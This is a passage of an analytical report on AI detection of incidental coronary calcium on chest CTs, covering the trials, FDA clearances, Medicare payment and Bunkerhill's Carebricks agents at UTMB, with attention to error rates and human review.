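American guideline writers had already directed doctors to consider incidental calcium in treatment decisions for adults without ASCVD. The recommendation appears in the dyslipidemia guideline of March 2026, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle*. It is in the strongest class, one step above the advice on which statin to start. Both have an evidence grade of B-NR, which is below the top grade and means that the support comes from non-randomised studies.

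A strong recommendation makes sense here despite the non-randomised evidence, because ignoring plaque that a doctor knows about would be hard to defend, and statins are cheap and well studied. But the recommendation covers only calcium that has already been found. It does not establish that hospitals should search their archives for more, which takes staff time and may bring in many patients with mild calcium. The American Heart Association's *Opportunistic Detection of Coronary Artery Calcium on Non-Cardiac Chest Computed Tomography*, a summary of its October 2025 statement on the practice, also called for more research on how accurate AI detection is and how to fit it into clinical work.

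The same guideline may also have made calcium findings less important in deciding whether to prescribe a statin. It makes nearly 25 million more American adults eligible for statins than the previous edition, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026). The largest increase was among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk but a raised thirty-year risk. Some patients with calcium on an old chest CT will now qualify for a statin on their calculated risk alone. For them, the calcium is another reason to start treatment, but it no longer determines whether treatment is appropriate.

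Stanford has planned a trial, called NOTIFY, large enough to measure heart attacks, strokes and deaths directly. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)* lists a target of 40,000 people. Participants must have had a low-dose CT for lung cancer screening in the past five years that showed a calcium score above 100, and must have no known ASCVD and no current cholesterol-lowering treatment. They are mostly current or former heavy smokers, whose risk is high enough for a difference in outcomes to show within a few years. The trial was due to start in March 2026 and is due to end in June 2032, according to Decentrialz's *NOTIFY New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday*.

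In one group, patients and doctors will receive the calcium score, a marked image and a specific statin recommendation. In the other, doctors will receive a reminder to calculate every patient's ten-year risk, along with a note that people who qualify for lung screening are usually at high risk. Maron's 2023 slides described a planned comparison with usual care instead. Using the reminder makes a benefit harder to show but the trial more useful, because it addresses a question CorCal Outcomes left open, whether calcium results add anything to a good prompt. The trial won't completely isolate the effect of the calcium results, since the researchers will contact patients directly only in the first group.

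Another Stanford-led study, HEARTWISE-ASCVD, will be three times as large but will address a narrower question. It will use an FDA-cleared algorithm on chest CTs from several health systems and notify 120,000 people either immediately or after six months, according to UCLA's *Health Enhanced Artery Risk Tracking With Widespread Implementation and Screening Effort*. The main measures are treatment and LDL. Because everyone will be notified within six months, the study can show whether notification works at scale but is unlikely to show whether it prevents heart attacks.

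### False alarms, extra tests and needless treatment

The most direct harm is telling people they have calcium when they don't. In NOTIFY-1, the radiologist caught these errors before any message went out. Khandwala gives the example of a health system that finds 9,000 patients at risk. If 11% of those findings were wrong, as in NOTIFY-1, about 970 people would receive a false warning unless someone checked. Blankstein described to Hall a study of 5,468 scans in which Nanox's newer software agreed with radiologists 91.4% of the time on whether the score was above 100. He considers that reassuring, but says a person still has to check that what the software marked is coronary calcium. That check takes up some of the time that automation saves.

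Anxiety seems to be a smaller problem. People in ROBINSCA who learned they had a high calcium score reported slightly more anxiety than others, but according to Patel and Williams, the difference was too small to matter clinically. Those participants had volunteered for heart screening, though, and an unexpected message about a scan from years ago could be more upsetting.

Extra testing costs money and can lead to further procedures. British guidance doesn't call for more imaging when patients have incidental calcium but no symptoms, so many of the additional stress tests in NOTIFY-1 probably had little value. Some may have been justified if the message prompted patients to mention chest pain they had never reported.

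Needless treatment is harder to judge, because a doctor cannot know which patients would have stayed well without a statin. By a rough calculation, messages to 1,000 people would lead to about 440 extra statin prescriptions and 130 extra heart tests if they had the same effect as in NOTIFY-1. Assuming that 10% of these 440 patients would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and that a statin prevents a quarter of such events, 11 would avoid one if they all took their pills for the full ten years. If only 62% did, as in the calcium group of CorCal Outcomes, about 7 would.

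More than 400 people would then have a prescription that did not help them in that period, and some would have side effects such as muscle pain. Many doctors and patients would accept this for a cheap daily pill, particularly as the benefit may continue beyond ten years. If the starting risk were 20% instead of 10%, twice as many people would avoid a heart attack or stroke, while the tests, side effects and staff's work would stay the same.

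The case for notification is therefore strongest for people with high scores who are not on treatment, and weakest for those with a trace of calcium. Low scores are also the least reliable. AI INFORM notified doctors about any amount of calcium, and nearly two-thirds of its patients had little. The 40,000-patient trial will include only people with scores above 100. A hospital that sets its software to flag any amount will find many more patients, but each message will prevent fewer heart attacks. It may also find more elderly patients with calcium than its doctors can handle. At the Beijing hospital, over 75% of outpatients aged 70 and above had calcium, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that clinicians could not act on every case.

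## 2023 to 2026: FDA clearance and Medicare payment

Companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market software in the United States for measuring disease on a scan. Bunkerhill got that permission for its coronary calcium algorithm in April 2023, two months after NOTIFY-1 appeared. By March 2026 the FDA had cleared nine of the company's algorithms. Medicare had no billing code for the calcium analysis until April 2026.

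### What the FDA checked

Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law on medical devices. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and differences in technology must not raise new safety questions or make the new product less safe or effective. Makers of high-risk devices, such as artificial heart valves, usually need premarket approval instead, which requires proving safety and effectiveness directly.

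Bunkerhill sells its first cleared algorithm as iCAC. FDA (2023) released the clearance letter, dated 25 April 2023, with a summary the company prepared. The predicate device was HealthCCSng, from Zebra Medical, which Nanox bought in 2021. Both products use deep learning to find coronary calcium on non-gated chest CTs taken without contrast dye.

iCAC accepts slices up to 5 millimetres thick, while HealthCCSng stops at 3. That opens it to many more routine chest scans. iCAC also gives an exact Agatston score, which neither HealthCCSng nor Stanford's 2021 model for chest CTs did, and it separates patients with no calcium from those with a little. Bunkerhill argued that these differences were minor, and the FDA found the two products substantially equivalent.

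The clinical evidence in the summary is a study of iCAC's accuracy. For this comparison, the FDA did not require Bunkerhill to show that iCAC benefits patients, such as by preventing heart attacks, or that hospitals can follow up on its findings.

### How accurate iCAC was

The accuracy study used 762 pairs of scans from nine sites, each pair made up of an ordinary chest CT and a gated heart scan of the same patient. The software scored the chest CT, and the researchers checked whether that score put the patient in the same group as the heart scan did (0, 1–99, 100–399, or 400 and above). It did in 79.7% of cases, above the pass mark of 73%.

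The other 155 or so patients were put in the wrong group, which can change the treatment that the 2026 guideline advises. The summary does not break down the errors by size, so mistaking a score of 95 for 105 counts the same as finding no calcium in a patient who scores 500.

The study also measured positive predictive value (PPV), here the share of patients placed in each group who belonged there. PPV ranged from 68.1% to 90.1%, above the 65% needed to pass. In the group with the lowest PPV, nearly a third of the patients belonged in a different group.

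As with the 2021 algorithm, these percentages may not hold in an ordinary hospital. Bunkerhill's sample had enough patients to test every group, so it probably contained a higher proportion of people with heavy calcium than a typical set of chest CTs.

Suppose the software correctly identifies 80% of patients with scores of 400 or more, and wrongly puts 4% of everyone else in that group. In a test sample of 1,000 people, 250 of whom have such scores, it would identify 200 patients correctly and include 30 wrongly, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of 87%. In a hospital where only 80 of every 1,000 patients have such scores, it would identify 64 correctly and include 37 wrongly, and the PPV would fall to 63%.

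The real drop could be smaller, since many ordinary patients have no calcium and the software is less likely to mistake them for heavy cases than to mistake a patient who scores 350 for one. The PPV of a zero result would probably rise, because more of the patients would truly have no calcium. A hospital can measure both effects by having a radiologist check a few hundred of the software's results on its own scans.

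The clearance also limits how doctors may use the results, which are "not intended to be used on a stand-alone basis". The software is meant to inform a doctor who is reviewing the case, and any further action should come only on that doctor's recommendation. This restriction fits the accuracy figures, since a doctor who looks at the scan can catch some of the errors. A hospital would be using iCAC outside its cleared purpose if it let an agent message every patient with a score above 100 without a doctor reviewing the results.

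### The nine cleared algorithms

Fierce Healthcare reports that Bunkerhill has nine FDA clearances. 510(k) Database, an independent index of FDA decisions, lists eight under the name BunkerHill Health. The FDA cleared the ninth, iCAC, under the name Bunkerhill, Inc.

| Algorithm | Cleared | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| iCAC | 25 April 2023 | Coronary calcium on non-gated chest CTs without dye |
| CAC (gated) | 27 September 2024 | Coronary calcium on gated heart scans without dye |
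| AVC | 27 January 2025 | Calcium on the aortic valve, on non-gated chest CTs without dye |
| BMD | 8 April 2025 | Bone mineral density, which is low in osteoporosis |
| AAQ | 1 July 2025 | Measurement of the abdominal aorta, where a dangerous bulge can form |
| ECG-EF | 19 September 2025 | Ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out per beat, from an electrocardiogram |
| MAC | 3 October 2025 | Calcium in the ring around the mitral valve, on non-gated chest CTs without dye |
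| Contrast CAC | 6 March 2026 | Coronary calcium on non-gated chest CTs with dye |
| Contrast AVC | 6 March 2026 | Calcium on the aortic valve, on non-gated chest CTs with dye |

FDA documents confirm the purposes of the calcium algorithms except Contrast AVC, whose description comes from the company, as reported in AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA clears Bunkerhill's AI for chest CT*. The purposes given for BMD, AAQ and ECG-EF are inferred from their names.

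Six of the nine measure calcium, and Bunkerhill used its earlier products as predicates for later ones. It compared MAC with AVC and iCAC, and Contrast CAC with iCAC. Contrast CAC's chain of predicates therefore goes back through iCAC to HealthCCSng. The company still had to test each new algorithm, but it could argue that the principle was familiar. The FDA took 45 days to clear each of the two contrast products, compared with 233 days for CAC (gated).

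The later clearances repeat the restriction on stand-alone use. FDA (2024) applied it to CAC (gated), even though gated scans provide better images for this purpose. The letter also refers Bunkerhill to guidance on when a software change requires a new submission, so a company that retrains a cleared model can't always install the new version under the old clearance.

The consultancy Innolitics republishes FDA records with short digests of the test results. According to its *Bunkerhill MAC*, 88.5% of the mitral calcium MAC reported was really there, and MAC found 86.7% of the calcium it should have. Its scores were close to the reference on average, but 95% of the differences were expected to fall between about 400 units too low and 387 too high. MAC looks better suited to finding calcium than to tracking small changes in one patient.

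Contrast CAC may matter more commercially than iCAC because it can read the many chest CTs done with dye, which iCAC cannot. Bunkerhill told AuntMinnie that its two contrast algorithms, developed with UCSF, Emory University and MedStar Health, were the first of their kind to be cleared. In tests on past scans from three US regions, Contrast CAC detected calcium in 95.7% of the patients who had it and found none in 92.9% of those who did not, according to Innolitics' *Bunkerhill Contrast CAC*. If half of a hospital's patients had calcium, about 93% of its positive results would be correct.

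Contrast CAC was less precise about the amount of calcium, which it reports as a volume in cubic millimetres. The average difference from the reference was about 25 mm³, but individual results could be off by around 200 in one direction or 250 in the other. Volume doesn't convert directly into an Agatston score, so a doctor can't tell from the result whether the patient is above the guideline's thresholds of 100 or 300. The result may still help in grading incidental calcium as mild, moderate or severe.

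### Which agents need clearance

Carebricks also runs agents that do not analyse scans. Whether the FDA regulates them depends largely on the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016. The FDA explains how it applies the law in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026.

The law exempts software that advises on care if it meets four conditions:

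- It does not analyse a medical image or a signal such as an electrocardiogram.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- Its advice goes to a health professional and not to the patient.
- The professional can examine the basis for the advice and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A separate exemption covers administrative work such as billing and scheduling.

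An agent that scores a scan fails the first condition even if a doctor supervises it closely, which is why Bunkerhill needed clearance for its calcium algorithms. But the same agent may also look up the patient's medication and show a doctor the relevant entry next to the guideline, and that part could qualify for the exemption. The FDA would then have reviewed the agent's measurement but not its reading of the record.

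Ranking referrals is harder to classify. Suppose an agent reads the referral letters of patients waiting for a heart clinic and suggests moving a man with fainting spells to the top of the list. The agent works from text, so it meets the first condition. The exemption is plausible if the agent shows a nurse the sentences it relied on and the nurse decides the order. It is hard to claim if the agent reorders the list itself and gives only a priority number, because nobody can check the basis for its advice.

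Sorting a patient queue by medical urgency is a clinical judgement, unlike sorting by date or insurer, which is arguably administrative. A patient wrongly placed at the bottom could come to harm while waiting. The revised guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate, but there is rarely only one appropriate place for a patient in a queue.

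An agent that drafts insurance requests is the least likely to need FDA clearance. American insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. The agent collects the diagnosis, test results and earlier treatments from the patient's record and enters them on the insurer's form, which is administrative support. It could need clearance if it also chose the treatment.

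According to Fierce Healthcare, UTMB uses agents to rank referrals and automate prior authorisation. None of Bunkerhill's nine clearances is for either task. That may be lawful, but it leaves the testing to the company and the hospital. An agent that overlooks a line in a referral letter can delay care, as can an algorithm that misses calcium, and the clearances provide no evidence of how often agents make that mistake.

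### How Medicare came to pay

Medicare pays hospitals for most outpatient services at fixed rates, each tied to a billing code. In June 2025, with help from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, Bunkerhill applied to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, for a code for calcium analysis. It applied through a process for new outpatient services that existing codes don't adequately cover.

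The company worked with CMS for several months and submitted the results of NOTIFY-1. The trial helped secure payment, although the FDA had not needed it for clearance. CMS then created code G0680, which took effect on 1 April 2026, according to its *April 2026 Update of the Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026). Fierce Healthcare gives the rate as $15.50 per analysis.

The code covers software that detects and measures calcium in the coronary arteries, on the aortic valve or both, and produces a report, so a hospital that runs both the coronary and valve algorithms on one scan can presumably bill only once. The wording doesn't distinguish between scans with and without dye, so the two algorithms for scans with dye, cleared less than four weeks earlier, widened the range of scans that might qualify. Bunkerhill applied for the code, but hospitals that use a competitor's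 software can bill under it too.

CMS placed G0680 in one of its new-technology payment classes, which it uses for services with too little billing history to price normally. Each class covers a range of costs, and CMS pays the midpoint, so a rate of $15.50 corresponds to a range of $11 to $20.

### Who can bill, and for which patients

The hospital bills Medicare and pays Bunkerhill under its contract with the company. The rate applies to outpatient hospital services, so it doesn't add a separate payment for admitted patients. Private insurers decide for themselves whether to pay.

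Medicare may deny a claim even if the service has a code. According to CMS's *Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary for billing staff, a code and a rate show only how Medicare pays for a service if the service is covered. The regional contractors that process claims decide whether the service was reasonable and necessary for the patient. Medicare generally pays for screening people without symptoms only when a specific rule allows it, as with low-dose CT for lung cancer.

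Some commentators overlooked this distinction. Jonathan Govette, chief executive of the lung-screening company Oatmeal Health, wrote on LinkedIn that CMS had created the payment specifically for opportunistic screening, and that every chest CT for pneumonia or an injury was now a heart risk test. Sean Bennett, Bunkerhill's vice president of operations, was more careful, telling Fierce Healthcare that the code was not a "blanket approval" for broad screening programmes and would reduce the financial risk for a subset of patients.

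Bennett's reading fits the CMS documents better. A hospital has a reasonable case for billing when a doctor wants the calcium measured because the result could change a particular patient's treatment. Its case is much weaker if it runs the software over five years of stored scans and sends Medicare a claim for each. It is less clear whether contractors will accept claims for new scans that the software reads automatically, and that question matters most to a company whose product is meant to check every scan.

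### What $15.50 adds up to

Medicare would pay hospitals $1.55 million for 100,000 analyses. A large health system might run the software on that many scans, but only a fraction would qualify for payment. If 40% of the scans were of Medicare outpatients and contractors accepted half of those claims, the health system would collect $310,000.

The $310,000 comes to about $34 for each of the 9,000 at-risk patients in Khandwala's example, less than the cost of an hour of a nurse's time. The hospital would have to use that money to pay for the software and for anyone who checks the result, reviews the record and contacts the patient. It could bill separately for later visits and tests, but Fierce Healthcare describes the financial return from follow-up care as unclear.

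The rate also limits what software companies can earn from calcium analysis alone. Even if all of the roughly 24.5 million American chest CTs a year qualified, the payments would total about $380 million, shared among all hospitals and their suppliers. Bennett said the payment was meant to reflect the modest additional cost of running such a programme and let hospitals recover it for some patients. On these numbers, the payment can do that, but it is unlikely to persuade a hospital that has no other reason to start a programme.

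Medicare pays far more for AI plaque analysis, which estimates the amount and type of plaque in the coronary arteries. The 2026 rate is $950.50, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025). That is about 61 times the rate for calcium analysis (G0680).

Besides price, the two services differ in the scans they use. Plaque analysis requires a dedicated heart scan with dye, which doctors usually order because they already suspect coronary disease. The analysis can show soft plaque that a calcium score misses. Far fewer patients have this type of scan, but the results are directly relevant to why it was ordered.

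Even so, the gap is a poor guide to medical value. The Discoveries in Health Policy blog post *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) explains that Medicare built its payment systems around physical costs such as staff time, equipment and supplies. With software, much of the hospital's cost is the developer's licence fee, so a developer that charges more can point to a higher cost, while one that keeps its price low, as Bunkerhill says it did, may end up with a low Medicare rate. CMS is also concerned that per-use fees could encourage hospitals to run more analyses than patients need.

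### The 2027 payment rules

In July 2026, CMS proposed an interim payment policy for medical software. It would put 36 codes into a new category called Software as a Medical Service, which covers software that produces clinical information and excludes ordinary hospital IT and billing programs. Auble (2026) explains in *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* that 21 of those codes would move into new-technology payment classes at roughly their existing rates. Software codes already in such classes would stay there.

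G0680 is already in a new-technology class, so its rate would stay at $15.50 under this approach. The American College of Radiology's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System Proposed Rule* (2026), a summary for radiologists, lists 15 of the 36 software codes, including plaque analysis but not G0680. Because the summary leaves out more than half of the full list, G0680's absence doesn't show whether CMS meant to include it.

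CMS issued the final rule in early November 2026. Muoio (2026), in *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, reported that the rule kept moderated versions of the main changes hospitals had opposed, which concerned drug discounts and where hospitals provide care. No change to G0680 is known, so $15.50 remains the best available figure for 2027.

The longer-term rate is less certain, because CMS describes 2027 as a transition while it works out a permanent method of paying for software. It asked whether to pay less when a hospital bills for several software services at once, which could affect a company with several algorithms that read the same chest CT. It also considered including payment for some other software codes in the rate for the main procedure. If CMS eventually did that with G0680, hospitals could still run the analysis but would receive no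 extra payment for it.

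## From single algorithms to AI agents: the Carebricks platform

Bunkerhill changed its product because its algorithm gave hospitals more findings than they could handle. Khandwala gave the example of 100,000 scans in which 9,000 at-risk patients are found. A nurse who needed ten minutes to review each record would spend 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, before anyone contacted a patient. Khandwala told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals had not done this kind of screening before, so no department had staff for it.

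Large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, also made new tools much easier to build. Khandwala told the Becker's Healthcare podcast that a model for one task used to take three to six months. He told This Week Health that a surgeon can now have an off-the-shelf language model search records for patients who might benefit from a weight-loss operation. Getting such a tool into daily use was still as hard as ever, so Bunkerhill began selling what hospitals need to put an algorithm to use, including connections to their systems, chart review and follow-up.

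Bunkerhill Health moved from single algorithms to a platform of AI agents in about a year. In October 2024, it was still promoting a single calcium algorithm, at Stamford Health in Connecticut (Bunkerhill Health, 2024). By 4 March 2025, it had a product named Careblocks, which ranked patients with significant findings and automated their follow-up (Bunkerhill Health, 2025). Elion's *Bunkerhill Health Careblocks*, a software directory entry, describes a product for imaging findings that already used language models to read radiology reports. The name Carebricks was in use by 17 September 2025, when This Week Health released its interview with Khandwala, so the product probably launched under that name between March and September. In the interview, Khandwala said that UTMB had more than 15 uses live, including insurance paperwork.

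### The calcium agent, step by step

The most detailed public account of a calcium agent is VentureBeat's *Breaking the intellectual bottleneck*, which describes UTMB's programme a few months after it began in late 2024. The article does not name Bunkerhill, but the hospital, the purpose and the algorithm's name, iCAC, match. Some details may have changed since.

UTMB's systems automatically send new CT scans to the software, whatever the reason for the scan. If a scan is mislabelled or never arrives, the patient gets no score and nobody receives a warning. Staff can catch this by comparing the number of eligible scans the hospital performed with the number the software processed. Bunkerhill assigns similar checks to its own employees, according to its job advert *Technical Implementation Program Manager*.

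**The algorithm scores the scan.** iCAC calculates an Agatston score, but in the study behind its FDA clearance, it put about one patient in five in the wrong risk group. At UTMB, a person confirms the score and the patient's risk tier before any automatic message goes out. This should stop many false alarms, but probably not missed cases. If a patient's true score is 140 but the software gives 40, no message is triggered, so there is nothing to confirm. To find such errors, UTMB has radiologists score a random sample of scans without seeing the software's result.

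**A language model reads the chart.** The agent checks whether the patient takes a statin or has seen a cardiologist. It can use structured fields in the EHR or have GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, read the doctors' notes. If a note says that a patient refused a statin his doctor recommended, a model that picks up only the drug's name would count him as treated, and he would drop off the list. Counting a treated patient as untreated is easier to fix because his doctor will see the message.

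Language models also sometimes hallucinate, producing statements that the record does not support. Peter McCaffrey, UTMB's chief AI officer, told VentureBeat that newer models still do this, but less often. UTMB therefore prefers tools that show the notes behind an answer, so staff can check it. A Carebricks product notice describes a feature that lets users limit a question to certain parts of the chart, such as medications or lab results. This excludes irrelevant material, but a search limited to the medication list would miss the refusal in the note.

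UTMB uses fixed rules to sort patients with scores of 100 or more into three tiers. Those with no known treatment or cardiology visit get a digital message, and their primary care doctor gets a note. Patients in this group who score 300 or more also get a phone call. Staff can inspect fixed rules more easily than a language model's judgement, but the rules will fit some patients badly. Someone who saw a cardiologist once, ten years ago, about a fainting spell might count as already under care. Someone with advanced cancer might get a message about a drug that takes years to provide a benefit.

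The person who confirms the tier could catch the second case by looking beyond the score. UTMB has not said publicly whether that person is a doctor or how much of the record they read. This matters because iCAC's clearance allows further action only on a doctor's recommendation.

When VentureBeat described the programme, the agent sent messages automatically while staff made the phone calls, though UTMB was piloting automated calls. Fierce Healthcare reports that Bunkerhill's tools can also schedule appointments. Someone has to check whether patients come in, because a message can go to an old phone number, or a primary care doctor may assume that cardiology has taken over.

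Once a patient comes in, doctors check the finding again. UTMB Health's *New AI-driven early detection tool leads to diagnosis of cardiac disease* (2026) describes a man who had a dedicated heart scan, a stress test and an invasive angiogram before surgery. With that many checks, a wrong score is unlikely to lead to an operation, and the more realistic risks are unneeded tests and missed patients.

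The check before messages go out was manageable at UTMB, where the software evaluated about 450 scans a month and identified only five to ten high-risk patients. Confirming 9,000 patients at two minutes each would take 300 hours. That is a fifth of the time it would take to review the charts by hand, but it is still enough work to tempt a busy reviewer to approve whatever the software suggests.

### An agent for insurance paperwork

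Prior authorisation takes doctors and their staff an average of 14 hours a week, according to a 2022 survey cited in Cleveland Clinic's *Automated Data Retrieval Expedites Prior Authorization Process*. Khandwala says UTMB uses Carebricks for requests involving specialty drugs, but Bunkerhill has not published a detailed account of how that agent works.

Duke University's health system built a similar tool, which probably follows much the same steps. *Using AI to Reduce the Burden of Prior Authorizations*, from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, describes how the tool pulls a patient's notes, lab results, orders, medications and diagnosis codes from the EHR. It combines them with the insurer's criteria for the drug and drafts the request, or an appeal if the insurer refuses. Duke made a separate version for each drug, starting with costly ones that insurers often turned down, such as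 the multiple sclerosis treatment Ocrevus.

If the tool uses an insurer's old criteria, the request may fail and the patient waits longer. A worse error would be a draft stating that a patient had already tried a cheaper drug when her neurologist had only considered it, because the hospital would then be giving the insurer false information. The natural time to check the draft is just before submission, when a staff member can compare it with the patient's record. Carebricks agents can complete tasks on outside systems, but Bunkerhill has not said publicly whether they submit insurance requests without approval.

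### How hospitals build and connect agents

Bunkerhill Health markets Carebricks as a "no-code" platform, meaning hospital staff can build agents without programming, but the company's employees appear to do much of the building. Khandwala told Becker's Healthcare that a chief AI officer or chief medical officer first decides whether an idea is worth pursuing. Bunkerhill's team then meets the people who have the problem, watches how they do the work by hand and reproduces it on the platform, so the hospital doesn't have to provide engineers.

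In another job advert, *Forward Deployed Product Lead*, Bunkerhill Health asks its staff to design the agents, write their instructions, compare the output with what clinicians expect and track down failures. They also turn finished agents into templates for other customers.

The hospital mainly contributes its knowledge of the work and its own rules. Cleveland Clinic, for example, believes some patients with moderate aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, could benefit from valve replacement earlier than guidelines advise. Khandwala said Carebricks can read and apply such local protocols.

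The company has given several figures for how long it takes to create an agent. Khandwala told This Week Health that an idea could become an automated workflow within a couple of hours, while Bunkerhill Health quoted UTMB executives as saying it took days. On Becker's Healthcare, Khandwala said it took two to six weeks to go from a first meeting to a live agent. These figures may cover different parts of the job, since building an agent is quicker than agreeing on what it should do, connecting the data and testing it. A hospital can probably expect a new agent to take weeks.

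Carebricks runs on top of the EHR, usually Epic, and also connects to the archive that stores scans. According to Bunkerhill Health, patient data can reach it in three ways:

- Extracts from the EHR's reporting database.
- HL7 messages, which hospital systems send one another when something happens, such as a new test result.
- FHIR, a newer standard that lets software request particular parts of a record.

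The platform has its own account in the EHR, so it can work without a staff member logged in. It can write results back as notes or other entries, or send them to outside websites. The choice of data feed affects safety. If the hospital refreshes an extract only overnight, an agent relying on it won't see a statin that a doctor prescribed that morning. Writing to the record is also risky, because the next doctor may treat an agent's mistake as fact.

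### What the company has not published

Most public information about testing comes from UTMB. Before launching the calcium programme, the hospital ran the algorithm on a balanced set of scans and compared its scores with radiologists' scores. It also checks whether radiologists miss other findings on images where AI has highlighted something, since the highlight may draw their attention away from the rest.

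These checks mainly concern software that reads images. Much less is known about the language models, which do the chart review. Bunkerhill has not published:

- which language models Carebricks now uses, or whether the company retests each agent when a supplier updates its model
- how often the models misread a chart
- which agents can act without a person's approval
- what errors hospitals have found after launch.

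Hospitals may get some of this information under contract, but patients and outside researchers cannot check it. Smith and Partridge (2026) examined UTMB's experience for KLAS Research in *Bunkerhill Health Carebricks 2026*, but only users with an account can see the full data. Bunkerhill Health said in July 2026 that it would spend part of its new funding on governance, monitoring and safeguards, but gave no details.

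### Who uses it

Fifteen health systems were using Carebricks by July 2026, according to Garfinkle, who named seven: Cleveland Clinic, Mayo Clinic, Ballad Health, Intermountain Health, Sentara Health, Endeavor Health and UTMB. McLaren Health Care in Michigan is another customer. Khandwala told Becker's Healthcare that more than 30 health systems were using the company's products, but that count may include some that use only a single algorithm.

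The platform processes over 200,000 CT scans a year, according to a job advert on Y Combinator. At the rate in Khandwala's example, it would identify about 18,000 at-risk patients a year.

McLaren Health Care, which has 12 hospitals, announced its programme in February 2026. The programme began with chest CTs from the previous 12 months and looks for calcium in the coronary arteries and the aortic valve, where it can be a sign of stenosis. Agents then review the patients' records and apply McLaren's own protocols to decide who needs follow-up. McLaren said it was one of five US health systems using AI to find valve calcium on routine chest CTs.

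Starting with a year of stored scans can identify a large group of patients at once, the problem in Khandwala's example. McLaren called the early findings "remarkable" but did not report how many patients it had found, contacted or treated. It may have more reason than most to run such a programme, because it also owns health insurance plans covering more than 242,000 people. If treatment prevents a heart attack in one of those members, McLaren saves the cost of the hospital stay.

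Local coverage shows that the technology is easily misunderstood. WCMU (2026), a Michigan public radio station, reported that the programme looks for changes between a patient's old and new scans, but McLaren's announcement describes measuring calcium on routine scans, not tracking changes. WCMU also contrasted the programme with generative AI such as ChatGPT. That contrast holds for the calcium algorithms, but according to Bunkerhill Health, Carebricks agents also use large language models to review medical histories.

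### One platform or many separate tools

Khandwala asked Garfinkle why a hospital should need 100 companies to solve 100 problems. A shared platform spreads the installation work over many agents, so later ones cost less to add. That may make it worth solving small problems that would never justify separate software. Lin writes that UTMB has already replaced several suppliers' tools with Carebricks, though as an investor he stands to gain from the case for a shared platform.

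McCaffrey expects AI models to keep improving, so he thinks a hospital gains most from getting good at using them. He told Fierce Healthcare that UTMB had chosen to "double down on platforms" for this reason. A hospital that had bought 20 separate tools would have to wait for each supplier to adopt a better model.

The drawback is that the hospital depends on one company, which has a team of just 30, according to its job adverts. If Bunkerhill raised its prices, failed or had a long outage, a hospital could lose 20 agents at once. A faulty data feed could also affect many of them on the same day. Moving to another platform would mean rebuilding the agents, because their instructions, rules and connections were made for Carebricks. A hospital can limit the damage by keeping its own copies of the rules and test cases.

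Some large centres build their own tools instead, though few community hospitals could do the same. Stanford University (2025) described ChatEHR, software inside its EHR that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart. Its developers had been working on it since 2023, which suggests that building a tool in-house can be slow.

Quality may also vary widely between agents that carry the Carebricks name. The calcium agent has an FDA-cleared algorithm and a randomised trial behind it, but an agent that a team builds in days to rank referrals starts with no comparable evidence.

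Building agents faster does not make testing them faster. If staff check an agent on 100 charts and find no mistakes, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard statistical rule. Among 9,000 patients, that would be about 270 errors. Ruling out an error rate above 0.5% would take about 600 charts without a mistake, and staff would have to repeat the test after any major change to the model or the rules. UTMB had 22 agents by July 2026, so one round of testing at 600 charts each would cover 13,200 charts, more than the list of 9,000 that the agents were meant to read for staff.

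## 2025 to 2026: results at the University of Texas Medical Branch

UTMB began with one Bunkerhill agent, for coronary calcium, in late 2024. By January 2026 it had more than 15, with dozens more in development, according to Bunkerhill Health. By July it had 22, according to Garfinkle.

Several of the agents follow up findings on scans, such as coronary calcium, lung nodules and aneurysms (bulges) in the aorta. Others rank patients waiting for specialists, prepare insurance requests, help clear patients for surgery or look for gaps in the records that support the hospital's bills. Bunkerhill has not published a full list or the number of patients each agent handles. The growth in the number of agents shows that UTMB's staff keep finding uses for the platform, but not how much they use each agent.

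UTMB also uses AI that Bunkerhill probably didn't supply. VentureBeat describes algorithms that alert staff to strokes and lung clots within seconds, and none of Bunkerhill's nine FDA clearances covers such algorithms. A hospital-wide improvement would therefore not necessarily come from the Carebricks agents.

### The published figures

| Result | Who reported it | Most important missing detail |
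|---|---|---|
| 11.7% of patients having routine chest CTs had significant calcium that nobody had addressed | UTMB, through Fierce Healthcare | How many patients, and what score counted as significant |
| A patient had a triple bypass after an agent flagged his scan | Bunkerhill Health | How many others had tests that found nothing serious |
| Urgent lung nodule cases handled 80% faster, and guideline-based follow-up doubled | Bunkerhill Health | The starting time and the starting rate |
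| Average wait for a kidney specialist cut by more than half | Bunkerhill Health | The wait for patients who still go to the clinic |
| Hundreds of thousands of dollars in added billing in one month | Bunkerhill Health | Whether the new codes were correct |

Neither UTMB nor Bunkerhill appears to have published a baseline, sample size, comparison group or error rate for any of these results. The closest thing to such data is VentureBeat's monthly count of scans and high-risk patients from early in the calcium programme. The Next Web cautions that the figures in the July announcement come from the company, cover one health system and have had no independent audit.

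UTMB's staff do not appear to have published a paper on the agents either. *UTMB Health AI Innovation Show and Tell*, McCaffrey's slides from a May 2025 talk, lists calcium detection and software to guide patients to care, but gives no results. The public summary of Smith and Partridge's KLAS Research case study confirms that UTMB's leaders use Carebricks to follow up incidental findings, prioritise referrals and interpret laboratory and imaging results. The summary contains no outcome figures, and KLAS cautions that its findings are not conclusive for all of Bunkerhill's customers.

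### Calcium findings and heart surgery

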